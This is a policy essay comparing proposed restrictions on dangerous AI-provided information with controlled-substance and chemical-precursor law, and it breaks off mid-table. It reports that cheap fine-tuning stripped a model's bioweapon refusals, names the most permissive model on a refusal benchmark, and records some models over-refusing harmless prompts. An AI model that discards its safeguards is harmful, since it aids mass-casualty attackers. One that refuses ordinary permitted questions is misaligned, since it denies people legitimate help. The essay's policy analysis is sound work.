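# Restricting dangerous information in AI systems on the model of controlled substances

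## The proposal and the laws it is modelled on

Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) models can explain much of chemistry, biology and computer security, and a small part of that information would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological or chemical weapon. Some proposals would have governments treat this dangerous information roughly as they treat drugs and hazardous chemicals. A public authority would keep a list of what it restricts. A threshold would separate potent information from everyday information, so the rule would not affect a pupil who asks how vaccines work. People with a good reason for access, such as researchers who study dangerous viruses, would apply for a licence.

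Some comparisons between AI and medicine draw on drug-approval law, and others on controlled-substance law. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology, made the first comparison at a US Senate hearing in 2023, when he asked for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to weigh risks against benefits before large-scale deployment. *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the FDA's governing statute as a consumer protection law, which keeps unsafe, ineffective or mislabelled products away from buyers. Controlled-substance law aims to prevent diversion, the regulators' term for drugs reaching people who should not have them. Even a pure, effective and honestly labelled medicine can do harm this way. A controlled substance is a drug or chemical that people may make, hold or sell only under legal conditions meant to prevent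 this.

### Getting onto the list

Before 1970 the United States regulated opiates and cocaine under one statute, marijuana under another, and stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens under a third. Congress merged these statutes into the Controlled Substances Act. The Act has five lists of drugs, called schedules, and nearly every duty and penalty depends on a drug's schedule. *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* (Kreit, 2026) sets out the criteria for each schedule, which appear here in shortened form with some familiar examples.

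| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Safety or dependence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | Severe dependence possible | Fentanyl |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
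| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Limited relative to III | Diazepam |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Limited relative to IV | Some codeine cough syrups |

Congress did not define "potential for abuse" or "currently accepted medical use". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that runs the system, has interpreted both terms strictly. As Kreit recounts, it required that a drug's chemistry be "known and reproducible", a test that a plant with many different strains cannot pass. It also took the number of marijuana users as evidence of high abuse potential, and it placed any drug of abuse without an accepted medical use in Schedule I, however mild. Those interpretations kept marijuana in Schedule I with heroin for half a century. Whoever drafts a list of dangerous information will have to define the key terms in the statute or accept that an agency will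 define them later.

The ordinary route onto a schedule is slow by design. The DEA can open a case itself, or the health department or any interested party can ask for one. The FDA then prepares a scientific and medical evaluation on eight statutory factors:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- evidence of its pharmacological effect
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
- the history and current pattern of abuse
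- the scope, duration and significance of abuse
- the risk to public health
- its tendency to cause dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already under control

The FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA recommends against control, the DEA cannot schedule the drug. Otherwise the DEA proposes a rule, takes comments and offers a hearing, and the losing parties can challenge the decision in court. Plaintiffs in a 2019 case calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug had taken about nine years on average. Congress can bypass this process and schedule a drug by statute, without any scientific findings.

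In 1984 Congress added a faster procedure for emergencies. To avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", the DEA may put a substance in Schedule I after 30 days' notice. It has to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended by a year while permanent proceedings are pending. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts may not review the order. In 2018 the DEA used this power on a whole class of substances chemically related to fentanyl.

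Underground chemists can alter a molecule faster than any agency can list the result, so the Act also covers analogues. An analogue is a substance that is neither approved by the FDA nor listed in a schedule, but whose chemical structure, or whose actual or intended effect, is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug. The law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug. In 1993 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that these criteria were too vague. However, a substance that resembles a controlled drug may not act like one. In 1985 the DEA temporarily scheduled two relatives of fentanyl, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, and let the orders lapse a year later. It eventually judged both "essentially inactive", but some states have continued to control them.

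Precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug, are on separate lists with lighter rules. Ephedrine, a decongestant that is also a starting material for methamphetamine, is on the stricter of the two American lists, while solvents such as acetone are on the looser one. These lists keep growing. The EUDA (2026), the European Union's drugs agency, reported new EU-wide controls on nine precursors, which followed its first risk assessments and applied from September 2026. In November, two committees of the European Parliament backed a further draft that would ban "designer precursors", chemicals that producers devise to get around the lists. The draft includes safeguards for legitimate research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026).

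The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals by how much peaceful use they have. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost none. A country may keep no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest industrial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. Companies declare their production above set quantities, and international inspectors can visit. The schedules determine what governments declare and inspectors check, but the ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends for a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

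### Concentration thresholds

Many dangerous chemicals are also household goods, so banning them outright would make little sense. American drug law sets some controls by strength. Codeine on its own is in Schedule II, but a cough syrup that contains other medicines and no more than 200 milligrams of codeine per 100 millilitres is in Schedule V. But the clearest model is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which governs chemicals that can be used to make homemade explosives.

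For example, anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide, a common bleach and disinfectant, at concentrations up to 12 per cent by weight. Members of the public need a licence for concentrations between 12 and 35 per cent. The regulation lets each country decide whether to offer licences, and in countries that don't, the public limit is 12 per cent. No member of the public may have it at concentrations above 35 per cent. These limits don't apply to professionals. A business or farmer with a demonstrable need can buy the stronger product once the seller has checked the buyer's identity, trade and intended use.

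The limits vary considerably by chemical. Members of the public need a licence for nitric acid above 3 per cent and cannot have it above 10 per cent. They need a licence for nitromethane above 16 per cent, but with one they may hold it pure. They may have sodium chlorate without a licence up to 40 per cent, but no licence is available for anything stronger, because the legislators found no legitimate use for it among the general public.

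The regulation gives three criteria for setting such a number: the threat the chemical poses, the volume of trade in it, and whether there is a concentration at which it still does its legitimate job but is much less likely to be used in a bomb. The third matters most. Dilution has to reduce the chemical's usefulness to bomb-makers more than its usefulness to legitimate customers, as it does for peroxide. Rules for AI apply the same idea when they set capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, or compute thresholds, which depend on how much calculation went into building it. Whether AI has an equivalent of dilution is a separate question.

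Sellers must report suspicious transactions in listed chemicals even below the limit, at almost any strength, except for complex mixtures that contain only traces. The European Commission may change the limits as misuse develops. A national government with reasonable grounds may impose a lower limit at once, though the Commission can later require the government to withdraw it.

### Handlers, records and research

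Almost everyone who handles a scheduled drug must register with the DEA. Manufacturers and distributors register every year, and pharmacies, hospitals and doctors register every one to three years. Patients do not register. Registration covers only specified activities, and the DEA grants it if this is consistent with the public interest, which chiefly means that the applicant can guard against diversion. The agency calls this a "closed system", in which a registered person is responsible for every dose until it reaches a patient or is destroyed.

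The controlled-substance system depends on drugs coming in measurable quantities, so that a missing amount shows up in the records. Registrants take an inventory every two years and record each delivery. Anyone who wants a Schedule I or II drug must order it in writing, with a copy to the DEA, and a central database tracks many of these transactions. Suppliers must watch for suspicious orders, including those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart from the customer's usual pattern. The DEA also caps annual national production of each Schedule I and II drug and divides the total among manufacturers. Storage requirements range from a locked cabinet in a doctor's office to a steel vault at a factory.

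The European rules on explosives precursors are lighter and give sellers most of the work. An applicant for a licence must show a need for the chemical, and the authority considers whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and any criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years. Sellers keep details of restricted sales for 18 months. They must also report within 24 hours any suspicious customer, such as someone who cannot explain what the chemical is for or who insists on paying a large sum in cash.

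Both regimes allow research, but the American one restricts it more. The European regime treats laboratories as professional users, which need no licence. In the United States, scientists can study a Schedule I drug only within a federally approved study. This makes it harder to produce the evidence needed to move a drug out of Schedule I, because the drug must first have an accepted medical use, and for decades the DEA would accept as proof only the kind of large randomised trials that the FDA requires for approval. Kreit lists the cost and scarcity of such trials among the reasons marijuana stayed in Schedule I.

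### Penalties and removal

American law punishes drug trafficking far more severely than poor record-keeping. A registrant who negligently keeps poor records faces a civil penalty, and one who does it knowingly can go to prison for up to a year. Dealing in large quantities of drugs such as heroin or cocaine carries ten years to life in prison, with fines of up to $10 million for a person and $50 million for an organisation. Simple possession can bring up to a year in prison.

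A doctor registered to prescribe controlled substances can still be convicted of distributing them illegally. But the Supreme Court held in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) that prosecutors must prove the doctor knew or intended that the prescribing was unauthorised. After that ruling, the Justice Department dropped its case against the drug distributor Miami-Luken and its executives.

The system works worst at removing a drug from the schedules or moving it to a less restrictive one. Campaigners first petitioned to move marijuana out of Schedule I in 1972 and lost the case 22 years later. The present attempt began in October 2022, when President Biden ordered a review. The health department abandoned the DEA's tests, and in May 2024 the Attorney General proposed Schedule III, but the hearings then stalled. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved part of the market, FDA-approved products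 and marijuana under state medical licences, into Schedule III. It relied on a provision about international treaties. Kreit points out that it never applied the scheduling criteria and that its reasoning appears to conflict with a 1977 appeals court decision.

By late October, within months of the change, the DEA had begun granting federal approval to more than 900 medical dispensaries, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*. The rescheduling of all other marijuana was still pending. The DEA posted eleven days of transcripts from the hearing on it under *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) and filed its final brief in November, according to Angell (2026) in *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*.

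Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, argue that the Act's whole design is at fault. They blame it for fuelling mass incarceration, blocking access to useful drugs and failing to stop the opioid crisis. They trace these failures to three problems. Bans backfire when users will pay almost any price, drug companies have unusually strong reasons to manipulate the market and its regulators, and experts cannot settle what are partly disputes about values. They would keep administrative scheduling but take it away from the DEA. The first problem comes largely from addiction and may not carry over to weapons knowledge. The other two seem harder to avoid, because a few wealthy companies also dominate AI, and how much risk to accept for the sake of open science is a dispute about values.

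### How an AI model is made and shared

A developer trains a language model by running a program that predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, whenever a prediction is off. A file of these weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry is spread across the weights, so there is no single entry that anyone can look up and delete.

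*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) distinguishes deploying a model, which means running it so that people can use it, from releasing it, which means handing over the weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, and users send in questions and get answers back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. The difference matters a great deal for regulation because a developer can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon but cannot recall copies of an open one.

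Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants told a Meta model that they wanted live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. The researchers then spent about $200 on extra training, and the altered model complied. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million on the original. A model can also make a false refusal, turning away a legitimate request such as a nurse's question about a toxic dose.

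### Three versions of the proposal

"Restrict dangerous information in AI" can mean at least three different laws, and an argument that sinks one may leave the others untouched.

The first would control particular facts. An authority would list them, such as the methods for making a certain virus more contagious, and restrict them wherever they appear, whether in a journal, a training dataset or a model. A US government advisory board on biosecurity applied a similar idea in 2011, when it asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key methods out of two papers on bird flu that could spread between mammals. The board reversed its position a few months later, after the researchers had revised the papers.

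A second version would leave the facts where they are and regulate what a model may tell each user, so that an anonymous user gets a refusal and a verified virologist gets help. This version is the closest match to a pharmacy counter, and developers already run a private form of it whenever they train a model to refuse. It assumes that someone controls who gets answers, which is true of a closed model but not of one running on a user's own computer.

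The third version would control who may build, release or hold model weights with certain abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, argued in comments to the US government that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that no significant harm will follow. A former Meta employee argued in Tech Policy Press for regulating open models, calling them "unsecured". American courts may well treat these versions differently. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the constitutional right to free speech probably covers the text a model writes but not its weights.

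The use-based view, which conflicts with all three, is that the law should respond to what people do with AI and not restrict its abilities. *What policy makers need to know about AI* links to an earlier essay by the same writer that argues for regulating usage instead of development. The newsletter Hyperdimensional makes a related objection, that software is a form of knowledge and hard to police, so a government worried about bioweapons would do better to control the specialised equipment and supplies that an attacker needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a case for instead regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced models, much as the law regulates banks and insurers.

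## How information differs from a substance

All three laws would borrow from regimes that legislators wrote for physical substances. Critics object that information can be copied freely, has no unit of measurement, and is often already public. They add that harmless pieces of information can combine into something harmful, and that the danger depends on who reads it. Some of these objections are decisive against one kind of law but barely apply to another.

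In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories are relevant here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared physicist may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility, even one already in print, because this helps an attacker choose among countless ways to do harm. Bostrom catalogued these hazards but did not estimate how common the harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

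A list of restricted facts can cover data hazards but can't easily cover ideas, which are often short enough to pass on in a sentence. A public list is also an attention hazard, since an attacker can use it to learn where to look.

### Copying and recall

A pharmacy can detect a missing vial of fentanyl by counting its stock, but a count won't detect a copied file because the original is still there. Anyone with the copy can make a thousand more at almost no cost, and no authority can collect them all. Howard (2023) points out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that anyone who obtains an AI model's weights can pass them to friends for free. He expects some people to obtain weights by theft, bribery or blackmail, and organisations with $100 million or so to train their own models. He therefore considers it pointless to try to control the spread of AI.

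Where facts are concerned, the history of the hydrogen bomb supports him. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing a writer's conjectures about how the bomb worked. The government failed, and MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* recounts how the attempt backfired. The lawsuit drew attention to the article, all but confirmed some of its guesses and turned the search for further details into a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed technical report from 1956, mistakenly declassified, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library.

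Model weights are harder to use than a magazine article. The 405 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a thief could carry them on a pocket drive. But running such a model takes a server full of specialised chips, and training one takes vastly more. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) sets out the argument that regulators could use this hardware to govern AI. It quotes earlier research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A handful of firms dominate the supply of chips, few developers can afford the largest training runs, and their data centres are hard to hide.

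But Kembery's main point is that this advantage is shrinking. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing, and he cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $100,000 in five years, which a small business or a well-funded cult could afford. Control over hardware can delay the spread of an ability by some years, but by very little once a developer has published the weights of a model that has it, as a number of developers now do.

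Closed services are different, as Howard more or less concedes. He argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model, or a pen, incapable of harm, so the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a narrow, tightly controlled service instead. He objects to this because the few people with full access would gain enormous power over everyone else. That is a serious objection, but it doesn't address whether control would work. The provider of a closed model can count each user's questions, keep the answers on file and close an account, much as a drug wholesaler watches for unusual orders, but it cannot track an answer after the user has pasted it into an email.

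### Strength without a unit

Peroxide labelled 12 per cent has the same strength in every bottle, but no comparable number measures how dangerous an answer is. Length is a poor substitute. According to Bostrom, a single sentence may be enough for an expert, while the staff of a Soviet weapons plant, discussed below, could not make an anthrax weapon from 400 pages of documents.

A regulator cannot always make an answer safer by weakening it, the way a manufacturer dilutes peroxide. A less detailed answer suits some readers. A pupil, for example, can learn why nerve agents kill without learning how to make them, and loses little. But a professional usually needs the details, which are often the same ones an attacker needs.

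Drug law depends less on measurable units than this objection implies. Officials have to judge a drug's "potential for abuse" because no instrument measures it. A regulator could similarly grade answers by how specific they are, how much work they would save and how bad the result could be. But the DEA schedules only a few drugs at a time, whereas a popular chatbot answers an enormous number of questions every day, so the regulator would have to turn its judgement into a rule that software can apply in a moment.

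A provider can count questions as a pharmacist counts tablets, but the count doesn't measure risk, since a thousand questions about algebra carry none and one about a pathogen might. Measuring the whole model looks more promising, either by testing how much it helps people or by adding up the computation used to build it. Computation at least has a unit, but it measures the effort behind a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

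### Harmless pieces

In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that they succeeded. MacKenzie mentions reports of undergraduates at Princeton and MIT who also drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified sources. A censor who checked each of these sources separately would have found nothing to remove.

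A language model may be able to do some of this assembly during training. A developer might remove a dangerous fact from the training text but leave hints scattered across thousands of documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) used harmless puzzles to test whether a model could recover a missing fact from such hints. In one, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on about 25,000 statements of the distances between five unnamed places and known cities. One place appeared only as "City 50337", and every reference city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer that it was Paris and could also answer questions about the country and its food. The prompts did not include the distances, and the model wrote out no reasoning.

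The method was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions in another puzzle. The puzzles were also toy problems, very unlike making a weapon. A set of distances, for example, has one solution that simple geometry can find. Still, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every puzzle given to both, and both models are now several generations old. Anyone who relies on deletion should assume that it works less well on stronger models until tests show otherwise.

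Chemistry has a similar problem, which the law handles with lists of restricted precursors. These lists work fairly well because a limited number of chemicals can be used to make methamphetamine, and because drug-makers use up their supply and have to buy more. Information can be reused indefinitely, and a list of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon would include much of what is taught in a microbiology degree.

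Even if the provider of a closed service can't list the pieces of dangerous information, it can see a user's whole conversation, and perhaps earlier ones, and notice when a series of ordinary questions leads toward something worrying. A careful attacker would spread the questions across several accounts or several companies' models. To catch that, providers would have to verify identities and compare records, much as American drug law uses a central database of transactions, and users would lose a good deal of privacy.

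### The same answer for different readers

An explanation of how a virus evades the immune system helps a vaccine researcher, but it could also help someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Leicht makes a similar point about whole models in *AI Is Not A Product*. A system that is an excellent tutor for children may also assist a dangerous criminal, because both uses draw on broad knowledge and a talent for explaining, and he considers these abilities "fairly inseparable".

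Drug law handles this better than anything else on the critics' list. Fentanyl is the same molecule in an operating theatre and on the street, and its legality depends on who has it and why. The United States has treated some information similarly. The FBI compiles people's arrests and convictions into rap sheets. According to the US Supreme Court in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), Congress had given banks, licensing officials, the securities industry and the nuclear power industry access to these, but the general public could not have them. An agency that shared them with unauthorized recipients could lose access.

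A patient who swallows a tablet has used it up, but a researcher who receives an answer still has it and can forward it, so a licence would need to impose a duty of confidentiality as well as a check before access. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the biodefence scholar argues that a tool is threatening only in the hands of people able to turn its output into something real. The interviewer adds that helping the few who could already make a weapon changes little, and that the people who matter are those who could do it only with the tool. Credentials are an awkward filter for that group because they admit people with enough skill to use what they are told, so checking an applicant's purpose matters as much as checking their qualifications.

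### Facts that are already public

Many critics say that a chatbot only repeats what is in libraries and on the internet. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology also concluded that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, because they offered nothing beyond what was on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a research review, quoted the commission that December and agreed, adding that information is only one part of a long process that ends in physical work. Both assessed the models available at the time. By April 2025, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment and decided that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks.

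Who gathers facts may matter even if every fact is public, as the Supreme Court explained in its decision on rap sheets. A CBS reporter and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company a state commission had linked to organised crime. Arrests and convictions are public events, so the journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a list of them.

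The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that nobody would have needed to invoke the Freedom of Information Act to get the summary if it had been freely available. The government used the term "practical obscurity" for the protection Medico stood to lose, which information has when anyone may look it up but few will take the trouble. The Court also accepted that a compilation can affect privacy more than its separate items do together.

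Chatbots reduce practical obscurity in much the same way. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that they answer follow-up questions, organise material and keep track of context between sessions, which a shelf of journals cannot do. They can also create attention hazards. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) reports that the microbiologist David Relman tested a chatbot for a major AI company and received tactical ideas he had not thought to ask for. The chatbot brought these possibilities to an expert's attention, even if each was already in print somewhere.

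The decision is much less useful as a legal precedent. The Court was interpreting one exemption in a statute about what the government must release from its own files, and it was protecting a named man's privacy. It said that the constitutional questions were separate, and cited an earlier case that bars states from punishing people for publishing certain facts from public records. The decision supports the claim that gathering scattered facts changes their effect, but it gives no authority to stop a private company from gathering them.

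Search engines have made more hard-to-find public information easy to find than any chatbot has, and the United States did not respond by licensing them. When an interviewer asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley what the internet had done for would-be bioterrorists, she said that it carries only knowledge people can put into words. Anyone who argues for treating chatbots differently has to show that they carry more than that.

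### What the text leaves out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building nuclear weapons relies on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody could. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how. Explicit knowledge can be written down, stored and sent, whereas tacit knowledge passes from person to person through shared work and can die out if no one practises it.

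Their best evidence comes from the first atomic bomb. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle well, and the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the job would be too easy. The original plan called for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on purifying plutonium, but many worked on tasks that had looked trivial on paper, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

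In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of the American bomb with measurements and a detailed description. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that copying it still took four years, slightly longer than building the original. Part of the delay came from having to make plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so the case is only suggestive. They also acknowledge that civilian industry can supply some of the missing skills, that later builders benefit from knowing the task is possible, and that someone willing to cut corners might build a crude device fairly quickly.

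Biology seems to depend on tacit knowledge even more, because living organisms react to small differences in water, air and handling. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet institute in Russia sent its anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received a sample and, as she told Hear This Idea, 400 pages of documentation, but its staff tried for two years and failed. They made progress only after the weapon's designers came to work beside them, and still needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions.

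She doubts that AI makes much difference here. A novice can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong, and correct advice is still only text. Some of the necessary knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any one member, and it disappears when the team breaks up.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that the barrier is overrated. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they argue that much of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate. Neither piece of evidence settles the matter, because explosives chemistry does not involve living organisms and accurate guidance in a dialogue does not show that a novice would succeed at the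 bench. *Bio hazards* describes one trial in which novices with chatbots completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

Tacit knowledge bears on the proposal in two opposite ways. If practical skill is the real obstacle, hiding facts achieves little. But a machine that could teach the skill would be far more dangerous than any library, because it would remove the obstacle that has made it fairly safe to leave the facts public. The Stepnogorsk staff lacked someone who could look at a failed batch and tell them what had gone wrong. Whether AI can fill that role has to be tested, and the answer may change with each generation of models. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told her interviewer that she did not think a machine could learn to judge whether cells look healthy, a prediction that regulators should keep testing. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding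 AI-enabled biological threats* says that AI may not transform the threat but could erode the need for tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

### Which objections defeat which law

A law restricting facts works least well, because it is nearly unenforceable once a fact is in print and anyone can copy it. No list of restricted facts could include every harmless fact that becomes harmful in combination with others, and the history of weapons programmes suggests that attackers seldom failed because they lacked the facts on such a list. The law would still have some use for facts that nobody has published yet, such as the methods in a manuscript under review at a journal, because a few identifiable people hold all the copies.

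A law on answers can withstand the objections if the model is closed, though one of them could still defeat it. Answers have no unit, so deciding which to restrict will take judgement, and the law will sometimes block harmless answers and allow dangerous ones. Providers will have to look at whole conversations, because harmless questions can add up to a dangerous request, and check who is asking, because readers differ. The objection that could still defeat the law is that the facts are already public. If chatbots turn out to coach people no better than a search engine does, the law has little to prevent. The law fails for a model that users can copy and run on their own computers, because no provider is there to refuse.

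A law restricting models has to take effect before release, because copying soon defeats it afterwards. Until then, a few companies hold the weights, and the chips can be counted. A model's ability to infer missing facts seriously undermines a law restricting facts, but it is a reason to regulate the model itself. A serious objection is that the same model serves good and bad readers, so withholding it deprives vaccine researchers as well as attackers. That loss is easier to justify for a few exceptionally capable models than for ordinary ones. As training gets cheaper, the law will be able to control any given level of ability for only a limited time.

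## Deciding which information to restrict

A law restricting AI answers needs a schedule, which is a written list of the answers a provider must withhold and from whom. So far developers have mostly written their own. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the Johns Hopkins researcher Jassi Pannu complains that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some developers make their best guess and leave data about viruses out of training. To improve on this, a legislature has to decide what kind of thing to list, whether to publish the list, and who may change it.

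### Topics, data or kinds of help

The simplest schedule lists topics, such as anthrax or nerve agents. It is easy to understand and easy for software to apply, but it restricts a historian of the Cold War as much as a would-be poisoner. A schedule of specific data, such as the genome of a particular virus, is far more precise, because a file is either on it or not. But it does not cover the same knowledge in another form, and someone has to add each new dataset.

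A schedule can also list kinds of help, such as advice on getting past the checks that DNA manufacturers make on their orders. This targets the harm most directly, since practical help was what the Stepnogorsk plant lacked. It is also the hardest kind of schedule to apply, because a person or program has to judge the substance of each answer.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2012 US policy for federally funded research. A project needed extra scrutiny only if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was also likely to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A laboratory could study a listed pathogen without extra scrutiny if it expected none of those effects. Drafters of AI restrictions could reasonably copy this approach, since it leaves most work on dangerous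 agents alone without naming each exemption.

### A schedule for chatbot answers

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a set of 542 test prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, is the nearest thing to a drug schedule for AI answers. It sorts the prompts into three classes. Models should refuse 249 of them for everyone, because they concern a narrow set of subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research that scientists need but others could misuse, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and models should answer these only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, and models should always answer them. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to restricted topics, such as general questions about virology, biosafety or bioweapons.

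Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed unanimous approval over three rounds of review. The writers varied the tone, length and framing so that a model could not pass by reacting to alarming words. Prompts about pathogens and toxins on existing government control lists have a separate tag, which would let a regulator withhold those answers even from verified researchers.

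The top class is stricter than Schedule I of the drug law. Scientists can study heroin with federal approval, but Marshall and colleagues propose that developers remove top-class material from training data and refuse requests for it from everyone except the researchers who check whether the removal worked.

The team gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. Three smaller models then voted on whether each reply contained the requested information. On the 398 prompts that models should refuse for the general public, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1 per cent. Only 10 of the 398 prompts drew consistent refusals from every model, so developers do not share even a rough list of what to refuse. An attacker can go to the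 most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 379 of the 398.

Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most reliable at refusing dangerous requests but answered the fewest harmless ones, at 76.3 per cent. The questions that it and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly refused clustered near the boundary and seldom concerned ordinary biology. Marshall and colleagues infer that defining the boundary more clearly would reduce these errors. That may be too hopeful, because experts are also most likely to disagree about cases near the boundary, and they would still dispute a clearer definition.

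Test results from SecureBio suggest that a model can refuse more dangerous requests without becoming useless. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5 per cent of the restricted prompts in May 2026 and 73.5 per cent on 2 July, while still answering nearly all the harmless ones. Over the same weeks, the refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.8, the only other model retested, held steady at about 95 per cent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats these shifts, all within the study's three months, as evidence that developers alter safeguards after release. A regulator who tests a model only at launch may therefore learn little about the service people use two months later.

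The finding that few models refuse harmless questions may already be out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers repeated tests from 6 October to 5 November. Most scores barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 per cent to 57 per cent. Even 57 per cent is well below the lowest score in the July paper.

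BioTIER measures how closely models follow a classification, but it doesn't test whether the classification is right. Nobody has shown that answers to the 249 prompts would help an attacker more than answers to the 149. The scoring also doesn't measure whether a reply was accurate, and the tests used single questions, with no attempt to trick the model or to ask in another language. A legislature that adopted the three classes would be relying on the judgement of a few dozen specialists at most.

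### A schedule for training data

Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University's law school and colleagues proposed a different schedule in *Science* in February 2026, for the data that developers use to train specialised biology models. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which summarises the article, the proposal is modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories and applies to new data about viruses. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), defines five Biosecurity Data Levels by what a model could learn from the data.

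| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
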